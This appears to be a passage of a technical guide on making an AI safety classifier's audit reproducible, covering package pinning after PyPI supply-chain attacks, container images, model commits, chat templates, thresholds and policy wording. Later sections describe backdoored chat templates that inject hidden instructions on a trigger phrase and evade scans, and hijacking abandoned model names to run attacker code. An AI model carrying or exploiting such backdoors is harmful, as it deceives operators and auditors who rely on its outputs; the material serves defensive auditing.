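On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which collected passwords, keys and other credentials. In 1.82.7, the malicious code ran only if a program imported the package. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) explains that installing 1.82.8 was enough, because the attackers had added a .pth file, which Python runs automatically. Code that runs whenever Python starts could also change a classifier's scores.

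LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure seems more likely. At LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, 40 minutes would produce only 68,000 installs, fewer than the reported downloads, while 152 minutes would produce about 258,000. The 119,000 downloads are 46% of that 258,000, in line with PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of installs were unpinned and fetched the latest version. This calculation is rough because it uses a weekly average, and installs may have been above average on the Tuesday of the attack, but it still suggests that a very large share of users had no effective pin.

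The second attack was on guardrails-ai, a framework developers use to check a model's inputs and outputs. NVD's *CVE-2026-45758* dates the malicious version, 0.10.1, to about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May. According to the security company Gurucul, the attacker stole an employee's GitHub access token and used it to trigger the project's automated workflows.

The table shows what a developer would have received during either attack. A cooldown setting makes the installer ignore releases until they reach a certain age.

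| How the developer chose versions | What an install would fetch |
|---|---|
| No version, or a range with no upper limit | The malicious release |
| Exact versions for direct packages only, with the attacked package as an indirect dependency | Usually the malicious release |
| Exact earlier versions of all packages | A clean release |
| A lockfile from before the attack | A clean release |
| A lockfile made during the attack | The malicious release, with a matching checksum |
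| A range with a three-day cooldown | A clean release |

LiteLLM's account supports the table. It lists two groups as at risk: people who installed LiteLLM without specifying a version, and people whose other packages installed it as a dependency. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because its build recipe pinned the dependencies.

Exact version numbers would have protected users from both attacks without checksums, because the attackers published new versions and left the old ones alone. Checksums would have mattered if the attackers had replaced the file for an existing version, for example on a company's private copy of the index. PyPI itself doesn't allow this. For most developers, the most valuable step is therefore to pin indirect dependencies. Checksums add protection against rarer attacks, and an auditor still needs them to identify the files.

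Attackers struck LiteLLM again on 21 October with version 1.107.0. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) found that the version's malicious code also ran every time Python started. According to the maintainers' account, summarized in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (Neely, 2026), the project's own release system built, signed and published the malicious version. Checking the signature would therefore not have revealed the attack, but an exact pin to an earlier version would have kept the package out. *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (Socket, 2026) reports that this time the attack also reached the project's container images. Developers who used those images therefore needed to pin them too.

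A developer who locks a malicious release may not notice when PyPI removes it. Installs from PyPI will start to fail, but a company's cache or wheelhouse can keep supplying the file, and the checksum will still match. Once someone publishes a warning, a team can easily find the problem by searching its lockfiles for the bad version. For users without lockfiles, LiteLLM had to offer scripts that search old build logs. It also compared the contents of earlier releases with the source code and then published the checksums of the releases it had examined. The comparison was necessary because a matching checksum shows only that a file hasn't changed, not that it came from the published source.

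### Pinning and security updates

The usual objection to pinning is that it preserves known vulnerabilities. If someone finds a flaw in a locked package, the service keeps running the flawed version until the developer updates the lockfile. A classifier processes text from strangers, so a flaw in the software that handles requests could be serious.

This is a good argument against pinning packages and never updating the pins, but a weaker one for leaving packages unpinned, because the packages on a running server don't update automatically. A service without pins gets the fix only when someone reinstalls the packages or rebuilds the image, and it gets every other new release at the same time. On 24 March, those releases could have included the malicious version of LiteLLM.

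The alternative is to update on a schedule and review each change. A tool such as Dependabot or Renovate finds new versions and proposes a new lockfile, perhaps once a week. An engineer checks which packages changed, runs the tests, and accepts or rejects the proposal. PyPA asks lockfile tools to write their entries in a consistent order, which makes the changes easier to read.

Many developers delay installing new releases, a practice called a cooldown, so that others have time to discover malicious ones. daily.dev's *Pip 26.1 Ships Dependency Cooldowns and Experimental Lockfile Support* cites research finding that a seven-day cooldown would have blocked 8 of 10 attacks. That delay would not have stopped the XZ backdoor, which went unnoticed for about five weeks. Willison calls cooldowns probably the best current defence but notes that they rely on someone else spotting the attack. If everyone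 waited, fewer users would be there to notice. Worried users sent PyPI 13 reports about the malicious LiteLLM versions, though security researchers also scan new uploads without waiting for anyone to install them.

A cooldown shouldn't delay an urgent security fix, so PyPI recommends combining cooldowns with a scan for known vulnerabilities. PyPI also notes that Dependabot and Renovate skip the cooldown for security updates by default.

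For a safety classifier, the review should also include the audit set. The developer can run the classifier with the old and new lockfiles on the same 10,000 prompts and list every decision that changed. This matters most for updates to PyTorch and other numerical libraries. Because the hypothetical classifier passed with no margin, even a routine update could make it fail. If an update fixes a dangerous vulnerability, it makes sense to install it first and run the comparison immediately afterwards. The audit record should then give the new lockfile's checksum and the period when the service ran on untested packages.

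The developer should keep the old lockfile and wheelhouse after the update so that an auditor can reproduce the original result. The auditor can install the old packages on a machine with no network connection, where a vulnerability in them does little harm because nobody else can send text to the machine.

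## Container images and the recipes that build them

A lockfile fixes the Python packages but not Python itself, the C library or other system software. Developers usually fix those with a container image, which stores the whole filesystem that a program needs. An auditor may receive the classifier's image, or only the Dockerfile, the recipe from which the developer built it. The image stays the same for as long as someone keeps it, but building from the Dockerfile often produces a different image each time. Measurements of these differences come from general software, but developers build classifier images with the same tools.

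### Layers, tags and digests

A Dockerfile for the hypothetical classifier might look like this:

```dockerfile
FROM python:3.12-slim
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y libgomp1
COPY requirements.txt .
RUN pip install -r requirements.txt
COPY guard.py policy.txt /app/
CMD ["python", "/app/guard.py"]
```

The first line names a base image, here a small Linux system with Python 3.12. The RUN lines execute commands, the COPY lines copy files from the developer's folder, and the last line sets the program that starts with the container. Each instruction that changes files adds a layer, an archive of the files it added, changed or deleted. Docker stacks the layers to produce the filesystem.

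The Open Container Initiative (OCI) publishes the standard image format. An image in this format has a manifest, a short file that lists the SHA-256 checksums of every layer and of a configuration file. The configuration file contains default settings, such as the start command. The image digest is the checksum of the manifest. If someone changes one word of policy.txt, the checksum of the layer containing it changes, which changes the manifest and therefore the digest.

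Recompressing a layer with another program can change an image's digest even if the files are the same, because the manifest lists the checksums of the layers as stored, usually in compressed form. The configuration separately lists the checksums of the uncompressed layers, which an auditor can compare instead.

A digest can also identify an image index, an optional part of the OCI format that lists versions of an image for different processors. Two auditors who use the same index digest, one on an Intel machine and one on an ARM machine, will run different images. An audit report should therefore cite the digest of the manifest for the platform the auditor tested.

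Most people refer to an image by a tag, such as "3.12-slim" in the first line above. The publisher can move a tag to another image at any time. Docker's *Building best practices* gives the example of Alpine, a small Linux distribution, whose tag "3.21" might point to version 3.21.1 today and to 3.21.4 in three months. A developer can prevent the change by writing the digest after the tag:

```dockerfile
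FROM alpine:3.21@sha256:a8560b36e8b8210634f77d9f7f9efd7ffa463e380b75e2e74aff4511df3ef88c
```

If a recipe pins its base image by digest, every later build starts from the same image. As with a lockfile, the developer has to update the pin to get security fixes. Docker offers a tool that proposes a new digest when the publisher updates the image.

### Keeping the image or keeping the Dockerfile

For their Docker study, Malka and colleagues also reviewed what 56 publications claim about Docker and reproducibility. Some claim that sharing either an image or a Dockerfile guarantees the same environment. Others warn that an old Dockerfile may build something different or fail. Few of the claims in Docker's favour were supported by measurements.

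A Dockerfile is short and readable, so a reviewer can see how the developer assembled the software, but it doesn't contain the software itself. Each build has to fetch the base image and packages again, so the result depends on what is on the servers that day. The COPY lines also need the developer's original files, which are easy to lose.

Two people can get different packages even if they build the same Dockerfile on the same day, because Docker saves the layers from earlier builds and reuses a layer if its instruction hasn't changed. Someone who ran the "apt-get" line above six months ago may get the old system packages from the saved layer, while someone building it for the first time gets the current ones. Docker's "--no-cache" option rebuilds every layer, but fetching a newer base image also requires the "--pull" option.

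An archived image avoids all of this because it already contains the files. However, it is harder to review, usually works on only one type of processor, and survives only if someone deliberately keeps it. Malka and colleagues found the original addresses of 3,620 images from 2023, but 2,079 of those images (57%) were no longer accessible less than two years later. The auditor should therefore keep a copy of the image as well as recording its address and digest in the audit report.

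The OCI format defines a folder layout for container images in which each file is named by its checksum, so an auditor can store an image on an ordinary disk and check every part of it years later with standard tools.

### Rebuilding old Dockerfiles

Malka and colleagues took 5,298 Docker builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023 and reran them less than two years later. They ran each build in a fresh virtual machine, using the exact source code version and the original build settings. They excluded builds that depended on secrets or on setup steps they couldn't repeat.

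Of the builds, 3,836 (72%) still worked. Missing base images caused only 43 of the failures. Of 121 Dockerfiles tested for Docker's official images, which experts maintain, 106 (88%) still built.

Both the original image and a new one were available for 1,116 builds. The comparison covered the files in each pair and, for the 1,096 pairs with readable package records, the installed packages.

| What had to match | Pairs that matched |
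|---|---|
| Image digest | 0 |
| Contents of every file | 4 |
| Exact version of every package | 70 of 1,096 (6%) |
| Major and minor version of every package | 271 of 1,096 (25%) |
| Major version of every package | 406 of 1,096 (37%) |
| Names of all packages, at any version | 573 of 1,096 (52%) |

Package versions are better evidence of real change than the zero in the first row, because Docker images normally record their build date and none of the developers had used the setting that keeps that date constant. In half of the pairs, at least 22.6% of the packages had a different version. Most of these changes were small, since less than 3% of packages in the typical pair differed in their major or minor version.

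Small package updates are harmless for many programs, but they make an audit result hard to check. If an auditor rebuilt the image and got a different catch rate, they couldn't tell whether the developer had reported the wrong number or a package had changed.

### The measured effect of recommended practices

Malka and colleagues then checked whether Dockerfiles that follow common advice are easier to reproduce. Most of their rules came from Hadolint, a program that looks for known mistakes in Dockerfiles. Some rules require version numbers for packages, others require developers to delete temporary files, and one requires an official base image.

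Following the advice explained little of the variation in reproducibility. R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a statistical model accounts for, was 0.05 for whether an image still built, 0.12 for the share of packages at the same exact version, and 0.27 for the share of identical files. Most individual rules had small effects, and a few rules about pinning versions seemed to make reproducibility slightly worse. The researchers suspect that other factors influenced these results, and they don't claim that any rule caused better or worse outcomes.

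The study is weak evidence against pinning because the rules test for only a weak form of it. A Dockerfile satisfies the rule on base images if it names a tag such as "python:3.12", although the publisher can move that tag. It satisfies the rule for pip if it specifies versions for the packages on the command line, although their dependencies can still change. None of the rules checks whether the developer pinned the base image by digest or installed from a lockfile with checksums. The study shows that a few version numbers in a Dockerfile aren't enough to keep an image's contents from changing, but not how well a complete set of pins would work.

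### Two builds made close together

Building the same Dockerfile twice can produce different images even when nothing on the internet has changed. Solarin (2026) tested this in *It's Not Just Timestamps* by building Dockerfiles twice in a row with the same tools on the same platform. The sample was 2,000 GitHub repositories with at least five stars and a Dockerfile changed in 2024. Of these, 1,123 had a Dockerfile that built.

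Of the 1,123 Dockerfiles, only 30 (2.7%) gave the same image digest when built twice without changes. Solarin then set the build tools to use the date of the last source code change in both builds, without editing the Dockerfiles. With those settings, another 209 (18.6%) gave matching digests. The other 884 (78.7%) still gave different images.

The two studies measure different problems. Malka and colleagues' rebuilds include everything that changed on package servers after the original builds. In Solarin's test, the servers had little time to change, so most of the differences came from the build itself. Someone who rebuilds an image a year later on another machine faces both problems and should expect fewer matches than the 21% that Solarin eventually reached.

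Solarin's example of a reproducible Dockerfile pins the base image by digest, fixes the dates and installs version 3.0.0 of Flask, a package for web services. Two builds gave identical images. But the Dockerfile doesn't pin Flask's own dependencies, so a new release of any of them can change the image. A lockfile would prevent that. The example also doesn't isolate the effect of the fixes, because the Dockerfile that failed also installed requests, a package the successful one leaves out.

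A mismatch can also be trivial. Solarin rebuilt an official image for the Go programming language and found that three of its five layers matched the published ones, including the 60-megabyte layer with the Go tools. The other two differed only in timestamps and similar details, and their sizes were within nine bytes of the published ones. Comparing layers lets an auditor skip those that match and examine only the rest.

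### Causes and remedies

Solarin used diffoscope, a program that unpacks two files and lists their differences, to find out why images still didn't match after the change of settings. The percentages below come from 954 diffoscope reports, which is more than the 884 repositories that failed. Solarin doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the percentages are best read as approximate.

| Cause | Share of reports | Example | Remedy |
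|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamps and other metadata | 100% | The time when the build created a file | Use a fixed date |
| File order | 78% | A program lists a folder's files in no fixed order | Sort the list first |
| System logs | 43% | The package manager records each installation time | Delete the logs |
| Caches and databases | 37% | pip or npm keeps copies of its downloads | Turn off or delete the cache |
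| Compiled files | 20% | Python bytecode contains a timestamp | Compile with a fixed date, or don't store bytecode |
| Random data | 9% | The build generates a random identifier | Generate it when the container starts |

Floating versions, which let the installer choose a newer package, do not appear in the table because two builds in quick succession will usually get the same package versions. Over a longer period, they are probably the main problem. Pinning base images by digest and Python packages with a lockfile fixes this.

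Most classifiers run on Python, which translates source code into bytecode and saves it in ".pyc" files. By default, each file contains the modification time of its source, so installing the same package twice can give different bytes for the same program. Solarin found this in an image with pydantic and requests, two common packages. A developer can set PYTHONDONTWRITEBYTECODE to stop Python from saving these files, but the service may then start more slowly.

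The developer has to delete logs and caches in the same RUN instruction that creates them. If a later instruction deletes a log, the earlier layer still contains it, so that layer's checksum and the image digest will vary from build to build.

Solarin also describes the Dockerfile of llama-cpp-python, a package for running language models. The Dockerfile starts from one of Nvidia's CUDA images and leaves pip's cache and the package manager's lists in the image. Solarin's proposed fix removes both, but it still identifies the CUDA image by a tag and installs system packages without versions. The fixed Dockerfile might therefore produce identical images if built twice today but a different one next month.

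Most of the differences in the table wouldn't affect a classifier's decisions. Solarin counts an image as "semantically reproducible" if its files have the same contents and only metadata differs, and found no such images among those that still failed. But the comparison treats an installation log like any other file, so this result doesn't mean that the programs behaved differently, and an auditor has to look at which files changed.

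### SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH

The standard remedy for timestamps is an environment variable called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH. Its value is the number of seconds since the start of 1970 in UTC, so 1767225600 means midnight on 1 January 2026. Build tools that support the variable use its value instead of the current time. Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH* lists many such tools, including the compilers GCC and Clang.

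Developers usually set the build timestamp, SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, to the time of the last Git commit, as Docker does in its example. Anyone with the same source code then gets the same date automatically. Changing the computer's clock wouldn't work as well, because the clock keeps running during the build, so a slow machine would reach the later steps at a different time from a fast one.

Reproducible Builds argues that a date taken from the source code is more informative than the time of the build, since anyone can build old software today. Some developers of build tools object that substituting this date for the build time is dishonest, but the argument seems right for an audit, where the relevant date is when the developer last changed the classifier.

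Setting the variable fixes the creation date in a Docker image's configuration, but not the dates on the files inside. To fix those, the developer also has to set "rewrite-timestamp=true", which is off by default because rewriting the layers takes extra work. BuildKit, the program behind Docker's builds, has had this option since version 0.13. The Reproducible Builds mailing-list post *Repro build of Docker images is now much easier (BuildKit v0.13 beta1)* explains that developers previously had to change the dates themselves with a long command in the Dockerfile. Red Hat's *Working with reproducible container builds* describes similar options for Buildah, another program that builds images.

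Docker had supported the variable only since February 2023, so it was still new when developers built the images in Malka and colleagues' study. This may partly explain why nobody in the sample used it.

SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH also doesn't control which packages the build installs. apt-get, the installer on Debian and Ubuntu, ignores it and fetches the current versions. Naming an exact version helps only while the server still has it, and Debian's ordinary servers drop old versions as new ones arrive. Reproducible Builds recommends a script that makes apt-get use Debian's snapshot archive, which keeps packages from past dates. The developer can then use one date for both the timestamps and the system packages.

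An auditor can sometimes add missing pins without editing the developer's Dockerfile. BuildKit accepts a separate policy file whose rules can pin a tag such as alpine:latest to a specific digest, or require a particular checksum for a file the build downloads. This only works if someone recorded the digests and checksums during the original build.

### Declarative builds with Nix and Guix

A Dockerfile is an imperative recipe. It lists commands to run in order, and the result depends on what is available when they run. Nix and Guix are functional package managers, which use declarative recipes instead. Each recipe lists everything that goes into a package, and the package manager treats the build like a mathematical function, so the same inputs should give the same output.

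Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, explain the process with a recipe for htop, a program that lists what is running on a computer. Nix builds it as follows:

1. The recipe gives the version of htop's source code and its SHA-256 checksum, and names the other packages that the build needs.
2. Nix looks up those packages in Nixpkgs, a shared collection of recipes. The developer chooses one snapshot of the collection, which fixes the version of every package in it.
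3. Nix computes a checksum from all the inputs and uses it in the name of the folder where the result will go. If any input changes, the folder's name changes too.
4. Nix runs the build in a sandbox, where the build can't use software that the recipe doesn't declare, even if the computer has it.
5. Nix stores the result in the folder. If a trusted server already has a folder with that name, Nix can download it instead of building it.

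If a developer forgets to pin a package in ordinary Dockerfile commands, the build installs the newest version. In Nix, forgetting to declare a package normally makes the build fail, so the developer notices the mistake. The developer can still run the classifier with Docker, because functional package managers such as Nix can produce standard container images.

The checksum in the folder's name identifies the build's inputs, not its output files. If a build records the time, two people can get different files in folders with the same name. To compare the results, an auditor has to compute checksums of the files themselves or use Nix's "--check" option, which builds the package again and compares the two copies.

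In the Nix study, Malka and colleagues rebuilt packages from 17 snapshots of Nixpkgs dating from 2017 to 2023, for a total of 709,816 builds. In every snapshot, more than 99% of the packages still built. Apart from a sharp drop in June 2020, between 69% and 91% were bit-for-bit identical to the originals, and the share generally rose over time.

These rates are much higher than the ones for Docker, but the Nix test was easier. The researchers rebuilt each Nix package separately and took its source code and dependencies from Nix's official archive. The Docker builds had to fetch theirs from many servers, some of which had probably changed or disappeared. The Nix rates therefore partly reflect the benefit of a good archive, which a Docker user could also create by keeping copies of the inputs. The researchers say they don't know how much of Nix's success comes from its design.

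A high reproducibility rate for packages doesn't imply an equally high rate for images that contain them. In April 2023, 98.28% of Python packages in Nixpkgs were identical when rebuilt. If a classifier had 60 such packages and each matched independently of the others, the chance of all 60 matching would be 0.9828⁶⁰, or about 35%. Failures tend to have shared causes, so the true figure could be quite different. For example, only 6.01% of Python packages matched in June 2020, because an update to pip had changed how it compiled bytecode.

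Malka and colleagues didn't measure Guix. It works in much the same way, but its rates could differ because it has its own collection of packages.

Nvidia distributes important CUDA libraries for GPUs, such as cuBLAS and cuDNN, as compiled files without source code. A Nix recipe can identify such a file by its checksum, so every builder gets the same one, but nobody outside Nvidia can compile it and compare the result. A reproduced image would therefore be good evidence of how the developer assembled the classifier, but would provide no evidence of how Nvidia built the libraries that do much of its arithmetic.

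Licences add practical problems. Guix's official collection accepts only free software, so users have to get CUDA from elsewhere. Nixpkgs has recipes for CUDA, but the project's build servers normally skip non-free packages, so the rates above are probably weak evidence about those packages. A developer who depends on CUDA's libraries should keep the original files in case Nvidia removes a download. AMD's ROCm is mostly open source, so others can build it independently, though it is a large and complicated set of packages.

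### What an image doesn't contain

The kernel is the central part of the operating system and manages memory and devices. A container image contains everything above the kernel, such as the C library, but the container uses the kernel of the machine it runs on. Two machines can therefore run the same image on different kernels.

The GPU driver also belongs to the machine. Part of the driver runs inside the kernel, and the rest consists of library files that programs load. When a container starts, Nvidia's container software makes the machine's copies of those files available inside it. The classifier then uses files that aren't in the image, so the image digest stays the same if an administrator upgrades the driver.

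A container image does not include the GPU it runs on, which can limit how long an archived copy is useful. Nvidia's newer drivers generally support programs made for older versions of CUDA, so an old image will usually start. But a GPU newer than the image may need code that the image's libraries lack. An auditor rerunning an image after many years may therefore have to find an old GPU as well.

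An audit record should list the image digest, kernel version, driver version and GPU model, along with anything the operator supplies when the container starts, such as a folder with the model's weights.

### Which one an auditor needs

| What the auditor wants to do | Archived image | Dockerfile and its inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the audit on the tested software | Needed | Not needed |
| Review how the developer assembled the software | Some help | Needed |
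| Check that the image came from the published source code | Needed | Needed |
| Install a security fix and test again | Useful for comparison | Needed |

Rebuilding an image from its Dockerfile requires the base image, the package files and everything the COPY lines copy. Without them, the Dockerfile is mostly useful as a description of the build.

If the auditor only needs to check whether the classifier caught 1,840 of the 2,000 harmful prompts, the archived image is enough, provided that it includes the model files or the auditor has them separately. Rebuilding the image would only add differences that the auditor would have to explain. If the developer can preserve only the image or the recipe, it should be the image, because even a good recipe can't replace a lost image.

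Sometimes the auditor gets only the Dockerfile, perhaps because the registry has deleted the image or a licence forbids the developer to share it. The auditor should then treat the rebuilt image as a new version of the classifier and record its digest. If the developer kept a list of the original packages, comparing it with the packages in the rebuilt image will show how much the software has changed. If the rebuilt image passes the audit, that is still useful evidence about the new version, but a failure wouldn't prove that the original result was wrong.

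An auditor who suspects a hidden rule, or who has to vouch for where the software came from, needs both the image and its recipe. The auditor first rebuilds the image and compares the digests. If they differ, as they usually will with an ordinary Dockerfile, the auditor can compare the layers and then the files. If only logs and timestamps differ, that is fairly good evidence that the image came from the stated source. If guard.py or one of PyTorch's libraries differs, the developer has to explain why before the auditor can rely on the source code.

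## Model files, prompts and thresholds

The hypothetical classifier's Dockerfile installs Python packages and copies in guard.py and policy.txt, but not a model. Many services download the model at startup or read it from a folder the operator supplies. A lockfile covers even less, since it lists only Python packages. The components that most affect what a classifier flags therefore need their own identifiers.

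| Component | What it does | Where it usually comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Produce the probabilities | Model repository |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbers | Model repository |
| Chat template | Arranges the instructions and the conversation | Model repository or wrapper code |
| Policy text | Describes what counts as harmful | Text file, database or wrapper code |
| Label parsing | Turns the output into a label or score | Wrapper code |
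| Threshold | Turns a score into a decision | Startup setting |
| Model code | Runs models that the standard library doesn't support | Model repository |

A label parser written for one classifier can't simply be reused for another. *CourtGuard* (2026) compares several classifiers. One puts its label between tags, another writes a reason and a score from 1 to 10 in a JSON-like format, and a third separates its reasoning from its final answer. A parser that searched the third classifier's whole output for "unsafe" might find the word in the reasoning and flag a harmless prompt.

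### Pinning a model to a commit

Hugging Face keeps each model in a Git repository named after the publisher and the model. A program that gives only this name gets the newest commit on the default branch, "main", so the same line of code can fetch different files after a new commit.

A commit identifier doesn't move, because Git computes it from the files and their history. Developers who use the Transformers library can set it as the "revision":

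```python
name = "example-org/example-guard-8b"
commit = "5f0c2e7a9b1d4c3e8f6a7b2c1d0e9f8a7b6c5d4e"

model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name, revision=commit)
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name, revision=commit)
```

The calls that load the model and the tokenizer both need the `revision` setting. If the developer pins only the model, the tokenizer still comes from the newest commit. The setting also accepts branches and tags, which can later point to a different commit, so an auditor should check that the value is a full commit identifier. If nobody recorded the commit, the developer's download cache may still show it, because Hugging Face's tools normally store the files in a folder named after the commit.

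The auditor should also record a SHA-256 checksum for each file. The commit identifies the version the developer requested, but someone could edit a file after the download. Checksums also work for copies that didn't come from Hugging Face. Git's identifiers generally use SHA-1, an older hash function, and researchers have produced different files with the same SHA-1 value.

Some repositories include Python code that the model needs. Transformers runs it only if the developer turns on "trust_remote_code". If the code comes from a different repository than the weights, the developer needs to pin it separately with "code_revision". No lockfile covers this code, although it can change every score. Weights saved in Python's pickle format can also contain code that runs when a program loads the file. The safetensors format doesn't allow this.

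### Model names with a new owner

A model's name can also pass to somebody else. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) explains that when a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the old name and upload a different model under it. The researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offered models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. They registered abandoned names and uploaded their own models, and deploying those models ran the researchers' code on both services.

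If a publisher deletes a model, users may notice because downloads fail with error 404. They are less likely to notice if the publisher first transfers the model to another account, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name (code 307) and downloads keep working. If someone then registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops and users get the new owner's files. Google has responded by scanning daily for models without a publisher.

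SC Media recommends pinning the revision or keeping a copy of the model. Pinning a commit works well because a new owner's repository won't contain that commit unless the new owner copied it, in which case the files are unchanged. Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms* quotes Garrett Calpouzos, a security researcher at Sonatype, as saying "names aren't provenance". An auditor should check whether the publisher's account still exists, whether the name redirects, and whether the developer's files match the recorded checksums.

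### Templates and tokenizers

A chat template can change while the weights stay the same, and even an unintentional change can affect the results. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested Llama 3 8B with and without its chat template on 36 threat-classification judgements. With the template, the model identified 6 of the 14 real threats and raised 6 false alarms. Without it, the model identified 8 and raised 8 false alarms. Accuracy was 61.1% both times, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden the difference. The sample is tiny and the model isn't a safety classifier, but the result shows why an auditor needs to know which template the developer used.

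Templates can also be changed maliciously. They are small programs, and Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that an altered one can add hidden instructions when a certain phrase appears in the user's text. Across 18 models, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present and didn't measurably change otherwise. Hugging Face's automated scans didn't detect the altered files. The researchers tested chat models and agents, so the effect on a classifier trained for one narrow task could be smaller. But an ordinary audit set would probably miss this kind of backdoor, just as it would probably miss a secret phrase in the wrapper code.

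A reviewer can check the template by comparing it with the original publisher's and reading any lines that differ. An altered template might have fewer than ten extra lines among hundreds, which are easy to miss without a comparison.

Tokenizer problems are harder to notice. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) attributes 12 bugs to misconfigured tokenizers or faulty tokenization code that split text in the wrong places. A checksum of the tokenizer file would catch a wrong configuration but not a bug in the program that reads it. An auditor can test for both by recording the token IDs for a few sample prompts and comparing them with those produced on the second machine.

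### Quantized copies

A quantized copy stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. One common method divides each weight by a shared scale and rounds the result to a whole number. With a scale of 0.0062, a weight of 0.7312 is stored as 118, which the program reads back as 118 × 0.0062, or 0.7316. The original weights are no longer in the file, so the copy has a different checksum and can give different scores. *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) accordingly lists Llama Guard 3 8B and its 8-bit version as separate models.

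A copy of a model may come from someone other than its original publisher. Fogel and colleagues explain that developers typically release full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the smaller files that many people run. Most of these are GGUF files, which each contain the weights, tokenizer and chat template. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files, with 3,130 distinct chat templates.

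One checksum covers all three components of a GGUF file, but it can't show whether the template matches the publisher's, so the auditor has to extract the template and compare the two. The audit record should also identify who made the GGUF copy and which commit of the original weights they used, since the original publisher's checksums don't apply to the copy.

### A threshold belongs to one version

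A score of 50% can mean different things in two versions of a classifier, even if both rank prompts in a similar order. In *PGuard*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three variants of a classifier on the same underlying model and chose thresholds separately for each. For drug crimes in users' text prompts, the thresholds were 25%, 36% and 83%, so a prompt scoring 50% would count as a drug crime in two variants but not in the third. *PGuard* has 29 harm categories, and each variant that also accepts images has separate thresholds for prompts and responses, with and without images, for a total of 116. An audit record may therefore need to include a threshold file with its own checksum.

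*When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) measured how much performance drops when one model's threshold is used on another, using models that decide when an assistant should offer help. The threshold that kept false alarms at 2% differed by more than a factor of three across six models. In the worst case, using another model's threshold lowered a model's F1 by 28.0 points. These were different models, so the loss from switching to a quantized copy of the same model should usually be much smaller.

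Even a small loss can matter, though. The drop Meta measured in its 8-bit version of Llama Guard 3 would be enough to make the hypothetical classifier fail. The developer could lower the threshold to compensate, but that might also flag more benign prompts. The developer should choose the new threshold using separate examples. If they used the audit set, the classifier would pass partly because it had been tuned on the test.

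The usual default threshold of 0.5 may be a poor choice for the original version too. On *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, F1 for ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B peaked at a threshold of around 0.1. An operator with a strict limit on false alarms might still reasonably choose a higher one.

Changing the threshold hardly affects some classifiers' decisions. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of the scores from a classifier that reasons before answering were at zero or one. Moving its threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would change almost none of its decisions, but the developer also can't use the threshold to correct for a change in the weights.

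### How much the wording of a policy matters

The template of *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) lists harm categories, as Llama Guard's does, but it also has a slot for an optional policy. Triton AI's example program instead sends the whole policy as a system message. In its guide, Triton AI advises developers to keep the policy in version control, which is good advice for templates and thresholds too.

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested two guard models and two versions of a general-purpose model by changing the order of the rules in a policy. On average, 66% to 89% of decisions stayed consistent, depending on the model. The accuracy of DynaGuard-8B, a guard model designed to follow custom policies, fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while the other guard model's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 67.1%.

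Li and colleagues also removed only the rules that a harmful example violated, so the example should have become acceptable. DynaGuard-8B changed its decision to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Confirming that a developer used a particular policy is therefore weak evidence that the classifier follows it. The researchers were promoting their own classifier, but the test is simple and their code is public.

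The most careful study of rewording, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026), tested "judges", which are general language models that label an AI agent's actions safe or unsafe under a written policy. Judges do much the same job as safety classifiers, though most have no special training for it. The researchers reworded a policy, and three people checked that each version kept the original meaning. Because judges sometimes change their answers even when nothing else changes, the researchers reran the original prompt three times and subtracted the rate at which answers changed between runs. They also tried switching from a strict policy to a lenient one.

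| Judge | Decisions that differed between identical reruns | Extra flips from equivalent rewrites | Flips from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The results for GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest judge tested, are consistent with no effect from rewording. Rewording had a small but clear effect on the other three. The largest effect that Weng and colleagues emphasize is 9.1%, from moving the policy's exceptions to the front, but their results also include 10.4% for Gemini when only the sentence structure changed. Gemini also returned many answers that the software couldn't parse. Counting those as flips would raise its figure from 7.6% to 26.6%, so the rule for handling unreadable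 output can affect the result more than the rewording does.

Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and review notes to the policy changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of decisions, mostly from safe to unsafe. Some of these changes are probably background noise, since the 10.5% was for GPT-5.4-mini. Still, it is safer to put a policy's version number in the audit record than in the text that the model reads.

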